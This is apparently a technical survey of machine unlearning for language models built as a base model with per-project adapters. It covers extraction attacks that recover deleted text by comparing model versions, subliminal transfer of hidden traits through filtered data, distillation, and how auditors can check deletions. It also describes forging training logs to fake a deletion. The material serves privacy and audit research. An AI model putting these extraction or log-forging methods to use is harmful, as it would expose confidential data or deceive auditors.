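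For example, suppose the next word in a removed report is "warming". The earlier model gives "pruning" a probability of 35% and "warming" 30%, so on its own it would write "pruning". The retrained model gives "pruning" 40% and "warming" 5%. Training on the removed report made "warming" six times as likely and left "pruning" almost unchanged, which suggests that the report's next word is "warming".

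Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of three collections, then retrained from the pretrained weights without a random tenth of the data. The table gives the percentage of removed texts whose continuation the attacker recovered exactly.

| Texts and model | Later model only | Earlier model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
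| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

These results are consistent with the guarantee of exact unlearning, since the retrained model alone reveals almost nothing about the removed texts. The attack succeeds because someone kept the earlier model, which alone accounts for most of the success for Llama-2-7B on news. The new concern is that releasing the retrained model helps the attacker, because comparing the two models shows which of the earlier model's predictions came from the removed texts.

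In a test with 1,000 artificial medical records, 100 of which were removed, the attacker knew details such as a patient's name, birth date and date of visit. Using both the earlier and later models raised exact recovery from 14% to 21%. Comparing the two helps most when the earlier model memorised the texts moderately well. If it memorised them thoroughly, the attacker hardly needs the later model.

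Wu and colleagues found no good defence. Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times as much as they had removed, lowered recovery only slightly. Adding noise during training lowered it to roughly the rate for the earlier model alone, but the later model lost most of what it had learned from the retained data. No change to the later model could lower recovery further, since the attacker can always use the earlier model alone.

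### Reconstructing text without a known beginning

*TRACE* (2026) removes the assumption that the attacker knows how a text begins. It targets approximate unlearning and assumes the attacker has the model's weights from before and after unlearning. Engineers, platform operators and auditors often have both, because organisations keep old versions for rollback, debugging and audits.

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In many models, unlearning changes the embeddings only of tokens used in the unlearning, so comparing the embeddings from before and after reveals which tokens the removed texts may contain. TRACE then searches for sequences of those tokens to which the earlier model assigns a high probability and the later model a low one.

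With Llama-2-7B and eight removed texts at a time, TRACE reconstructed 90% to 96% of the texts exactly, across six unlearning methods and two collections. A similar search that ranked its guesses using only the earlier model's predictions recovered 8% to 38%. With 128 removed texts, TRACE's rate was still above 70%. These models had trained on the texts five times, which makes memorisation unusually strong. Larger models were generally easier to attack than small ones.

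The attack was weaker when the attacker had only output probabilities and not the weights. For a small model that had trained on the texts four times, exact recovery fell from 51% to 28%, because the search had to consider every token in the vocabulary. Using exact retraining on the same model instead of approximate unlearning reduced recovery to 5%, even when the attacker had both sets of weights.

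Wu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their attack gained more from an exactly retrained model than from an approximately unlearned one, because unlearning had damaged the second model and made its predictions less useful for comparison. The two attacks use different evidence. Wu's attacker knows how the text begins and needs an undamaged later model to compare with the earlier one. TRACE has no starting text and relies on the marks that a targeted update leaves in the weights, whereas retraining changes weights throughout the model. Neither result supports keeping an old version of the model after either kind of unlearning.

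### Old copies of an adapter

Anyone who keeps a copy of adapter k's file can attach it to the base model and ask questions about the project. The file is only 35 megabytes, so it fits on any memory stick, and the base model is either public or still in use at the lab. The lab can also restore the knowledge by accident if it rolls back to last month's release after a failed update, because this restores every adapter in that release. The lab therefore also has to delete the backups of the adapter, or the keys that decrypt them.

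Deleting a whole compartment, however, does not help the holder of an old copy in the way Wu and colleagues describe. In their experiments, retraining produced a new model to compare with the old one. With compartments, the later model is W₀ without the adapter. W₀ existed before the project began, so anyone with it and the adapter file could already compare the model with and without the adapter.

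When a lab retrains an adapter to remove one document, somebody who has both the old and new adapters can compare them to look for the document's text, because they differ only by that document's influence and any randomness in training. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of removed data made little difference to their attack, though they did not test removing just one document or use LoRA adapters. The lab should destroy the old adapter before it releases the new one. SISA's checkpoints carry the same risk, because comparing two neighbouring ones shows what a slice of the training data contributed.

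TRACE would probably work less well on adapters. LoRA usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, so comparing them would give no list of candidate tokens, and the attacker would have to search the whole vocabulary. The attack could still be useful to someone who had stolen an adapter but didn't know what to prompt it with.

Saved probabilities are a subtler risk. Some evaluation tools record the probability of each token the model wrote and of the most likely alternatives, so their logs can reveal more than a transcript of the same answers. If a log came from an agent using adapter k, anyone who also had the base model could run the same text through W₀ and see which words the adapter had made more likely. But a log is much less useful than the adapter itself. Wu and colleagues' attack combines the two models' predictions at every step, and a log contains predictions only for the recorded text,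 so it can't supply the ones the attack needs once the reconstruction departs from that text.

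## Models trained on the compartment model's outputs

Another model can also be trained on the text and probabilities that adapter k produced. That model, a descendant of the adapter, stores whatever it learned about the project in its own weights, so deleting the adapter does not change it.

### Distillation, planned and unplanned

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to make small models that perform nearly as well as large ones. In hard distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In soft distillation, it learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. Write p_T(v) and p_S(v) for the teacher's and the student's probabilities of token v. At each position, soft distillation commonly minimises

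Σ_v p_T(v) log(p_T(v)/p_S(v))

which is zero when the two models agree on every token. If the teacher gives "pruning" 70% and "merging" 25%, its text shows the student only the word it wrote, while the probabilities show that both were likely.

Suppose the teacher is the base model with adapter k. Write X for the prompts, Y for the teacher's outputs, S₀ for the student's starting weights and s for the random seed. The trained student is

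S = h(S₀, X, Y, s)

Y depends on adapter k, and therefore on the project's documents, Dₖ, even though the adapter is not among the training inputs. After training, the lab can delete the adapter, and even Y, without changing any of S's weights.

A lab can also distil a project's knowledge into its next general model by accident, since training that model on agents' logs amounts to hard distillation. If some of the logs came from runs with adapter k, the new model's own transcripts may then pass that knowledge on to its successor. Keeping only the transcripts of successful runs won't prevent this, because this filter keeps correct and useful findings.

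The partner's contract may not clearly cover the student, which trained on the adapter's answers rather than the partner's documents. The definition of exact unlearning more clearly excludes the student from the reference system, because without project k the student would have trained on different outputs.

### How much memorised material a student inherits

Students often memorise much less of the original training text than their teachers did. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 12 billion weights on a million web passages and distilled it into one with 1.4 billion. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages and the student 0.07%, compared with 0.17% for a model of the student's size after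 ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model did not. A student trained by soft distillation memorised 18 of these, and one trained by hard distillation memorised 50.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a small model to predict a passage's exact words even when the passage is too hard for it. Soft distillation lets the student stay uncertain where it can't match the teacher's confidence.

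These low rates are only modest reassurance for the lab, because its student may be as large as the teacher and a research finding can leak in far fewer than 50 exact tokens. By contrast, *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations memorised more than models of the same size trained on the original data. Exact matches were 3.4% higher, and a measure of extractable memorised text was 57% higher.

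Soft distillation can even pass on facts that are missing from the student's training data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 randomly chosen labels. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Because the labels were random, the students could not work out the missing ones from the sequences alone. Students that saw 20% of the sequences still gave the correct label for 21% of the others, and students that saw 80% did so for 65%. Random guessing would have been correct 0.1% of the time.

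The same paper shows how this can happen in a simpler case. A linear model with 1,600 weights, the teacher, memorised about 2,000 examples with random labels. A student model trained on the teacher's raw scores for about 1,600 of the examples then labelled at least 99% of the others correctly. Each score gives the student one equation in the teacher's unknown weights, so about 1,600 scores let it solve for the weights and recover everything the teacher memorised.

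A large language model has far too many weights to solve for in this way, and the GPT-2 students never fully recovered their teacher. The students also trained on the same kind of question as the test. The lab would come closest to this setting if it distilled adapter k on some of the project's experiment records after removing the most sensitive ones. The student might then predict the outcomes of the missing experiments. Saving only the teacher's few most likely answers would probably reduce the leak, since accuracy on the unseen examples fell in related experiments with smaller networks when the researchers set the lowest probabilities to zero.

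### Subliminal learning

Deleting every passage about the project may not be enough to make a lab's transcripts safe. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that appear unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. The researcher then trains a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and asks it for its favourite animal. In one such experiment, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student named the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from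 an ordinary teacher.

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small Pythia models. When both started from the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and in those cases the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the typical rise to 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a common starting model, but it is then usually tiny.

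Compartments make it likely that the teacher and student start from the same model. The teacher is W₀ with adapter k, and the lab will often train the student from W₀ too, perhaps as an adapter for another project.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer with full fine-tuning. So did Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) in *Subliminal Steering*, where they implanted the teacher's trait more strongly. Both sides agree that the effect occurs in students trained as LoRA adapters, so the dispute matters little for a lab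 that trains its students that way.

Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased existing sentences, and the researchers filtered out content related to the trait. Of five animal preferences, two still passed strongly to the student and two weakly. Cleaned transcripts could carry traits in the same way.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token, so there is no teacher text to inspect. Tang and colleagues transferred animal preferences this way after screening the text for animal words. A few hundred different samples, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 samples. If a lab used adapter k to grade another model's writing, a search of that writing for project secrets might find nothing, even though the adapter had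 influenced every training step.

### Whether research findings can pass this way

To give the student a preference for cats, training only has to make it favour something the base model already knows about. The result of a secret experiment would be new information that the student had to learn.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Beyond Owls*, that new knowledge can pass from a teacher model to a student. They created a neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, a rule no language model could have seen in pretraining. They taught it to a teacher with 50,000 examples, then had the teacher continue lists of words and answer general questions. They removed everything that contained digits or words from the task. They then trained a student, which began as the same model as the teacher, on the rest, using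 the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position.

The student learned part of the rule. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula fitted to the real examples. The untrained model explained none of it and rarely answered with four numbers. But a student trained on the teacher's text alone, without the probabilities, learned only the format of the answers. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

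Existing skills passed more easily from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student only on the text of 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in the most favourable setup, but did not improve when the student was a different company's model. Students also picked up a conditional rule. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. With text alone, the researchers needed 50 times as many sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

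Other results suggest that specific facts rarely pass to the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a trait transfers when a steering vector represents it well. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's hidden states, pushes its behaviour in one direction. One such vector can represent "likes cats" much more easily than it can represent thousands of separate experimental results. However, steering vectors probably don't explain everything that passes. Dubiński and colleagues found that the best one they could train matched their student on ordinary test inputs to the random network but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

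Morgulis and Hewitt tested whether a teacher model could pass whole statements to a student through number sequences, including the false claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. When they put the statement in the teacher's prompt, the student did not pick it up. When they instead trained a steering vector to make the teacher produce the statement, the student gave it a higher probability, though still a low one. They recovered more from the sequences than the student's answers showed by training a new steering vector on them. With this vector applied, the original model accurately described the hidden statements. The teacher's vector encoded only one statement, whereas a project's adapter holds thousands of facts, so each fact would probably leave a much fainter trace.

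None of these experiments tested whether a student trained only on unrelated text can pick up a particular finding from a teacher trained on secret documents. The evidence so far suggests that a specific finding is unlikely to pass through carefully filtered text. Partial transfer is more plausible if the student receives the teacher's probabilities and starts from the same base model. A general skill, such as designing better experiments, is the most likely to pass and would be the hardest for the lab to detect. Even if no finding passes, the student's weights still depend on Dₖ, so filtering can't make the student exact.

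### PURGE: limiting how far a deletion spreads

A lab that knows it will distil its models can plan for later deletions. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) introduces PURGE, a method that extends SISA's separate shards to a teacher and a student. Ordinary distillation loses this separation because every part of the student learns from the teacher's combined output, so removing one record from the teacher's data means retraining the whole student.

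PURGE gives each part of the student its own group of teacher parts. If the teacher has 32 parts and the student has eight, each student part learns from four teacher parts.

1. The developer divides the student's training inputs into eight shards, one for each student part, and each shard into four chunks.
2. For a given student part, teacher 1 labels the first chunk. Teachers 1 and 2 label the second by averaging their outputs, and so on until all four label the last.
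3. The student part trains on the chunks in order. The developer can divide each chunk into smaller slices and saves a checkpoint after every slice.
4. When somebody withdraws a record from the data of, say, teacher 3, the developer retrains teacher 3 and has the updated group label chunks 3 and 4 again.
5. The developer restores the student part's checkpoint from just before chunk 3 and repeats the training from there. The other seven student parts never depended on teacher 3, so they stay as they are.

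With N student parts, c teachers for each part and r slices in each chunk, PURGE retrains the student faster than the ordinary method by a factor of

N · (6c²r + 6c)/(4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

With eight student parts, four teachers per part and one slice per chunk, the factor is 8 × 120/90, or about 10.7. With 32 student parts, each part has one teacher, so the fraction equals 1 and the factor is 32. With one student part and 32 teachers, the factor is only about 1.5. Nearly all the saving therefore comes from splitting the student.

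Quan and colleagues measured speed-ups nearly as large as predicted, up to about 32 times, over 100 removals on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These speed-ups count only the time to retrain the student. Splitting the student among separate teachers gave about the same accuracy as ordinary distillation under SISA, scoring 97.16% versus 97.08% on MNIST and 83.09% versus 83.44% on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the teacher scored only 30.5%, and both kinds of student scored 26% to 27%.

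All of these models are small image classifiers, most with four layers, and their parts' predictions can simply be averaged. A language model split into 32 parts would have to run 32 models for every token, each trained on a fraction of the data. Nobody has shown that PURGE works for language models split this way.

The lab could apply the same idea with adapters. It would start from a student base that no project has influenced and add a separate adapter for each project, taught only by the teacher's matching adapter. When project k closed, the lab would delete both adapters without retraining anything. The argument for exact deletion applies here under the same conditions, though Quan and colleagues did not test this approach.

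### Agents that keep training on their own work

Retraining can fail when a system generates its own training data. *When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studies robot controllers that keep learning after deployment. Five clients share one model. Each uses the model to attempt tasks, then trains on recordings of the successful attempts, called rollouts. A server combines the clients' updates into a new shared model, which produces the next rollouts.

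Suppose the model learns a task from data that is later withdrawn. By then, the clients have stored successful rollouts from a model that already had the skill. Those rollouts are not part of the withdrawn data, so a developer who retrains on everything else teaches the task again. Retraining on the retained data is the usual way to get a reference model, but it fails here because the retained data depend on the forget set.

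The experiments used two models, MiniVLA with one billion weights and π₀ with three billion, on ten simulated tasks. Each had a frozen base and one shared LoRA adapter. After five rounds of training came a request to remove a set of recordings, all of one client's data, or one task. The researchers followed the system for eight more rounds and measured how often it reproduced the removed behaviour, as a percentage of the rate before the request. The last column of the table shows the true reference, which was trained without the withdrawn data or any rollout influenced by them. MUTE is the researchers' own method.

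| Model and request | Retrained on retained data | MUTE | True reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA, recordings | 93.1 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| MiniVLA, client | 80.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| MiniVLA, task | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π₀, recordings | 64.5 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| π₀, client | 61.9 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| π₀, task | 81.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 |

The failure is clearest in the task requests. A MiniVLA model that had never been influenced by the withdrawn task could not do it, while one retrained from scratch on the retained data recovered it completely. Keeping 20% of the influenced rollouts brought back 98.9% of the behaviour. Five recent unlearning methods did no better on this request, with rates between 96.7% and 100%. For the other requests, some of the behaviour is legitimate because the model can also learn it from the remaining recordings. MUTE's 31.7% on the first row is well below the true reference's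 62.3%, so it suppresses more than deletion requires.

MUTE applies negative preference optimization to the adapter and blocks later updates in directions that would restore the behaviour. It also estimates how strongly the withdrawn data influenced each stored rollout. The server gives every version of the model an influence score, starting at 1 when the data enter training, and each rollout's score is 0.6 times that of the version that produced it. Clients stop training on rollouts that score 0.15 or more, so a version's rollouts count as safe only if its own score is below 0.25.

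These scores barely distinguish influenced rollouts from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.51. The method works because its threshold excludes nearly everything the clients collected after the withdrawn data entered training. Excluding so much data can reduce performance on the remaining tasks. After a client's data were removed from MiniVLA, the success rate on those tasks was 40.5% with MUTE and 56.2% with retraining.

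The lab's agents could follow the same loop if the lab trained them on their own successful runs, although the study used robot rollouts rather than research transcripts and did not use separate adapters for separate data. After deleting adapter k, the lab should exclude from training every transcript that an agent wrote with the adapter active, even those that don't mention the project, and then every transcript from models trained on those. It can do this without influence scores if its records show which adapter and model produced each transcript. If the lab uses each project's transcripts to train only that project's adapter, the loop stays within the compartment.

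### Distillation as a way to remove knowledge

Distillation can also fail to pass knowledge on to the student model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. They trained two students to imitate, in both languages, the outputs of a reference model that had seen only the English text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

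Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the reference model. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, however, the student that started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same rate. The same happened in a second experiment, which removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. A model can therefore imitate a reference model almost exactly and still have the old knowledge in its weights.

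A developer who needs unlearning has no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, then distilled each result into a student that started with random weights. All the students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained only on English. The students' robustness depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had damaged addition and subtraction and left some multiplication intact, and its student was the least robust.

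Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a cheaper version, UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise and repairs the damage by distillation:

θ = (1 − α)θ_u + αβN

Here θ_u is the unlearned weights, N is random weights and β is the strength of the noise. A larger α destroys more of the old model and requires more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. On the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with a pretrained two-billion-weight model, UNDO improved resistance but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU score in that test, perhaps because the researchers had the resources for only a short repair.

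Subliminal learning does not contradict these results, because it is strongest when the student and teacher start from the same weights, and a student with random weights does not share its teacher's. But if the student starts from the lab's clean base, W₀, and the teacher is W₀ with adapter k and some training to suppress the project, traces of the project might pass to the student through the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues did not test this combination.

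These findings suggest that a lab should switch adapter k off before distilling anything meant to outlast the project, but this is an inference because none of the experiments used a removable adapter. With the adapter off, the teacher doesn't depend on Dₖ, so its outputs can't carry anything from the project, subliminally or otherwise. The student then doesn't depend on Dₖ either, provided that its starting weights don't and that the prompts don't come from project k's files or transcripts. It doesn't need random starting weights or an unlearning step.

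If the base has learned from the project, switching off the adapter does not remove all knowledge of it. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the lab could suppress the remaining knowledge in the base, then distil that model into a student with random initial weights. The student would probably resist relearning better than the suppressed base, but Dₖ would still have influenced its teacher, so the partner would have no guarantee of exact removal.

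## What an auditor can check after a deletion

After the lab deletes adapter k, the partner may send an auditor to confirm that the knowledge is gone. The auditor can question the remaining system about the project, which gives behavioural evidence, or examine how the lab made and destroyed its files, which gives process evidence. The contract forbids keeping anything trained on the partner's data, and the system's answers can't prove that the lab complied. But they sometimes reveal a forgotten copy that is missing from the lab's records.

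### Testing with questions

Suppose the auditor draws 300 prompts at random from a long list of questions about the project and finds no leaked information in the answers. A system that leaked on 1% of the list would pass this test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate on such prompts is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. Neither bound applies to other kinds of prompts, such as questions in another language or a long research task in which the secret method would be useful.

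A leak rate of zero may also be the wrong target, since a clean base model that can work out the method in 4% of attempts will reveal it about 12 times in 300. The auditor should therefore give the same prompts to the base model, W₀. If W₀ runs on the same software and hardware as the live system, with random sampling turned off in both, its answers should match the live system's word for word. A mismatch suggests that some server is still running something else, perhaps a build with the adapter merged into it.

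An auditor can learn more from one leak than from 300 clean answers. If the system produces a canary code that W₀ could not have guessed, a copy of the project's knowledge has survived somewhere.

Clean answers from an approximately unlearned model are even weaker evidence, because the developer may have tuned the model to pass this kind of test. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that a model's outputs can pass an unlearning test while its internal representations stay the same. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (ICML 2025) reports that a stricter audit still detected unlearned texts with very high confidence.

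*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) argues that developers should give users positive evidence of deletion. The developer measures how much less probable each text became after unlearning, then checks whether this score separates the user's texts from everyone else's. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested in the paper passed this check while also making the model forget the texts, preserving its other abilities and hiding which texts the developer had removed.

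Their remedy trains the model on the audit score until the user's texts are about 400 times less probable per token. To keep the answers fluent, the system drafts each one with the original model and rejects drafts whose score is too high. The deployed system therefore still contains the original model and everything it learned from the user's data, so a lab that used this method could pass the audit while breaching its contract. Even the plain comparison needs the original model, so a lab with a duty to delete would have to run the comparison before destroying the adapter and keep only the result.

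### Why weights don't prove how they arose

If the model's answers are unreliable, the auditor might ask for the weights and the training log. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that these can't prove unlearning either, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given document.

Their argument starts from an ordinary training step. The model processes a batch of b examples and moves its weights w by the average of their gradients:

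w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, w_t)

Here η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss on one example. Only the average gradient over the batch affects the new weights. For a model with one weight, a batch with gradients 2 and 4 has the same effect as a batch with gradients 1 and 5. Somebody who sees the weights before and after the step can't tell which batch the developer used.

A dishonest developer can fake a deletion by altering the training log. The developer keeps the trained model, finds every logged batch that contained the withdrawn example, and substitutes a batch that omits the example but has nearly the same average gradient. An auditor who repeats the steps in the altered log gets almost the same weights, although the developer never retrained the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits by sampling many alternative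 batches and choosing the closest match. With 1,000 examples in each batch, the weights after the forged step were about 0.000001 away from the recorded weights. Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients differ less from one another.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a developer can make is about the unlearning procedure it used, and that outsiders must be able to check that the developer followed it. Closeness to a retrained model is not enough, because a developer could forge a training log and claim that closeness without changing the model.

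The practical threat from forging depends on how much error the auditor tolerates. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so auditors usually allow a small discrepancy. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this noise and found that the errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a strict auditor would catch them. They cite Baluta and colleagues, who argue that an auditor should accept no error at all and prove that existing attacks can't reach zero. Suliman and colleagues consider that rule unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available. They conjecture that finding a valid substitute batch with exactly the same gradient may be computationally infeasible.

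Exact forging is easy, however, when there are two copies of the same document. If another project's folder also holds the partner's report, the lab can name that copy in its log instead, and the replay will match exactly. The auditor therefore has to check where the documents came from as well as how the lab trained on them. Thudi and colleagues make a similar point about verifiable computing, which can prove what data went into a calculation but not that the developer was entitled to use them.

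### What a hash of the base proves

For adapters, the auditor can avoid much of this dispute by relying on dates instead of a training log, which could be forged. Before project k starts, the lab computes a cryptographic hash of W₀ and gives it to the partner. After the deletion, the auditor hashes the base model on the lab's servers. If the hashes match, the weights are the same as before the project, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Documents that did not exist when the lab computed the first hash can't have influenced those weights.

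The argument does not work for documents older than the base model. If the partner wrote half of its reports before the lab finished W₀, copies of those reports could have been in the pretraining text. The hash of W₀ also does not cover the other adapters, which the lab trained while project k was running. The auditor needs further evidence in both cases, and each kind of evidence still requires the auditor to take something on trust.

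| Evidence | What it proves | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash of the base, dated before the project | The base has not changed since that date | That users' requests go to this file, and that no older project document was in its training text |
| Training logs of the other adapters, with replay | The listed documents produce the recorded weights in the steps replayed | The other steps, and the origin of the documents |
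| Signed deletion record | Somebody with the signing key stated what the lab destroyed and when | That the statement is true and no other copies exist |

The deletion record is the weakest of the three, because no inspection can prove that a 35-megabyte file has no copy anywhere. The lab can keep the deleted adapter's hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights, so that an auditor can search the lab's disks for matching files. This search would miss a copy saved in another number format.

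### Replaying the other adapters

The auditor can check another adapter by repeating parts of its training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for clients who pay another company to train a LoRA adapter. The trainer hashes the frozen base, records every training step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps. The auditor chooses which steps to examine only after the trainer has sealed these records, so the trainer can't give those steps special treatment. The auditor then restores the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the chosen step and requires the result to match the trainer's record bit for bit.

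Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating and poor at catching a single bad step. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For 10 picks out of 200 steps, the chance is 5% with one false step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. Replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps in between, which raised the chance from 23% to 55% in one of the settings that Xia and colleagues examined. But a lab could train on one forbidden document in one step, and to be 95% sure of picking that step, the auditor would have to choose 190 of the 200.

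In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in 100 training steps. An audit set to check ten random steps found one fault on its eighth check and stopped. The researchers found the other two by directing the audit at them. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145. In separate runs on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. Making replay exact made training 13% to 50% slower on the 7-billion-weight model, mostly because the trainer has to use slower calculations that always add numbers in the same order.

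The order of addition matters because computers round. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since each 4 is too small to change the rounded total, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Different processors add long lists in different orders, so a calculation that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on another. Xia and colleagues' auditor therefore needs the same type of hardware and the same software as the trainer.

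In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction for an entire pretraining run. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, published a hash for every step, and released a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step of the 1.6-billion-weight model's training on an ordinary processor or graphics card and get exactly the same bits, so many volunteers could together check the whole run. The calculations took about five times as long as they would have with standard software. A lab could use this method to show that no older project document was in its base model's training text, but because it is so slow, the lab would probably choose a dated hash wherever the dates allow.

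Replay also poses a specific problem for deletion, because each saved checkpoint contains the adapter's weights at that point in training. An audit trail for adapter k is therefore a set of extra copies of the file the lab promised to destroy. The lab should delete those checkpoints too and keep only their hashes.

An auditor who replays the training of the other adapters also has to read those projects' secret documents. One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and is designed to resist forged logs. But a proof or a replay can only show that the weights came from the listed documents. If another project's folder contains a paraphrase of the partner's report, that project's adapter will still pass.

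### A logged training run and its replay

In the 2025 version of *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X combines several of these checks in one workflow. The trainer writes a 32-byte record for every microbatch, a small group of examples that the model processes together. The record holds a hash of the examples' identifiers in order, the random seed, the learning rate, the update number, the group size, a mark showing whether an update followed, and a checksum. It contains no training text. A run with 800,000 microbatches needs about 26 megabytes of records.

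When someone asks a lab to remove data, the lab first searches for near-duplicates and adds them to the forget set. It then replays the run from a checkpoint saved before training reached any of those examples, using the recorded seeds and learning rates. If an update has no examples left, the lab skips it. The loss has to be a sum over the examples, not an average, because removing one example from an average would give the others more weight.

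To show that the replay worked, Abdullah X trained a second model from the start without the unwanted examples and compared hashes of the two models' weights and optimizer states. A lab could copy one hash from the other, so an auditor has to run either the replay or the retraining to confirm the match. The lab also records each action in a signed manifest, a permanent log of the request, the method, the test results and the hashes of the files involved. An auditor can use the signature to check who wrote an entry and whether anyone altered it later, but not whether the entry is true.

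Full replay is slow, so a controlling program tries cheaper methods in this order:

1. It deletes the adapter, if only adapters learned from the affected data. It first checks that the base stayed frozen and that nobody merged the adapter, the main conditions of Guarantee G2. If either check fails, it goes straight to replay.
2. It reverts recent updates, if the affected data entered training so recently that the lab still has the stored changes to the weights.
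3. It applies an approximate update, if the request is urgent, and then briefly tunes the model on retained data.
4. It replays the training from a clean checkpoint.

The program tests the model after each attempt and tries the next method if the model fails. This makes sense for the approximate update, but for recent reverts the pseudocode checks only whether the latest affected update is recent enough to undo. If the model also learned from the same documents months earlier, the program would undo the recent updates, leave the older influence in place and rely on the tests to detect it. A revert also discards what the model learned from other documents in those updates, so the lab has to retrain on those other documents to reach the reference model.

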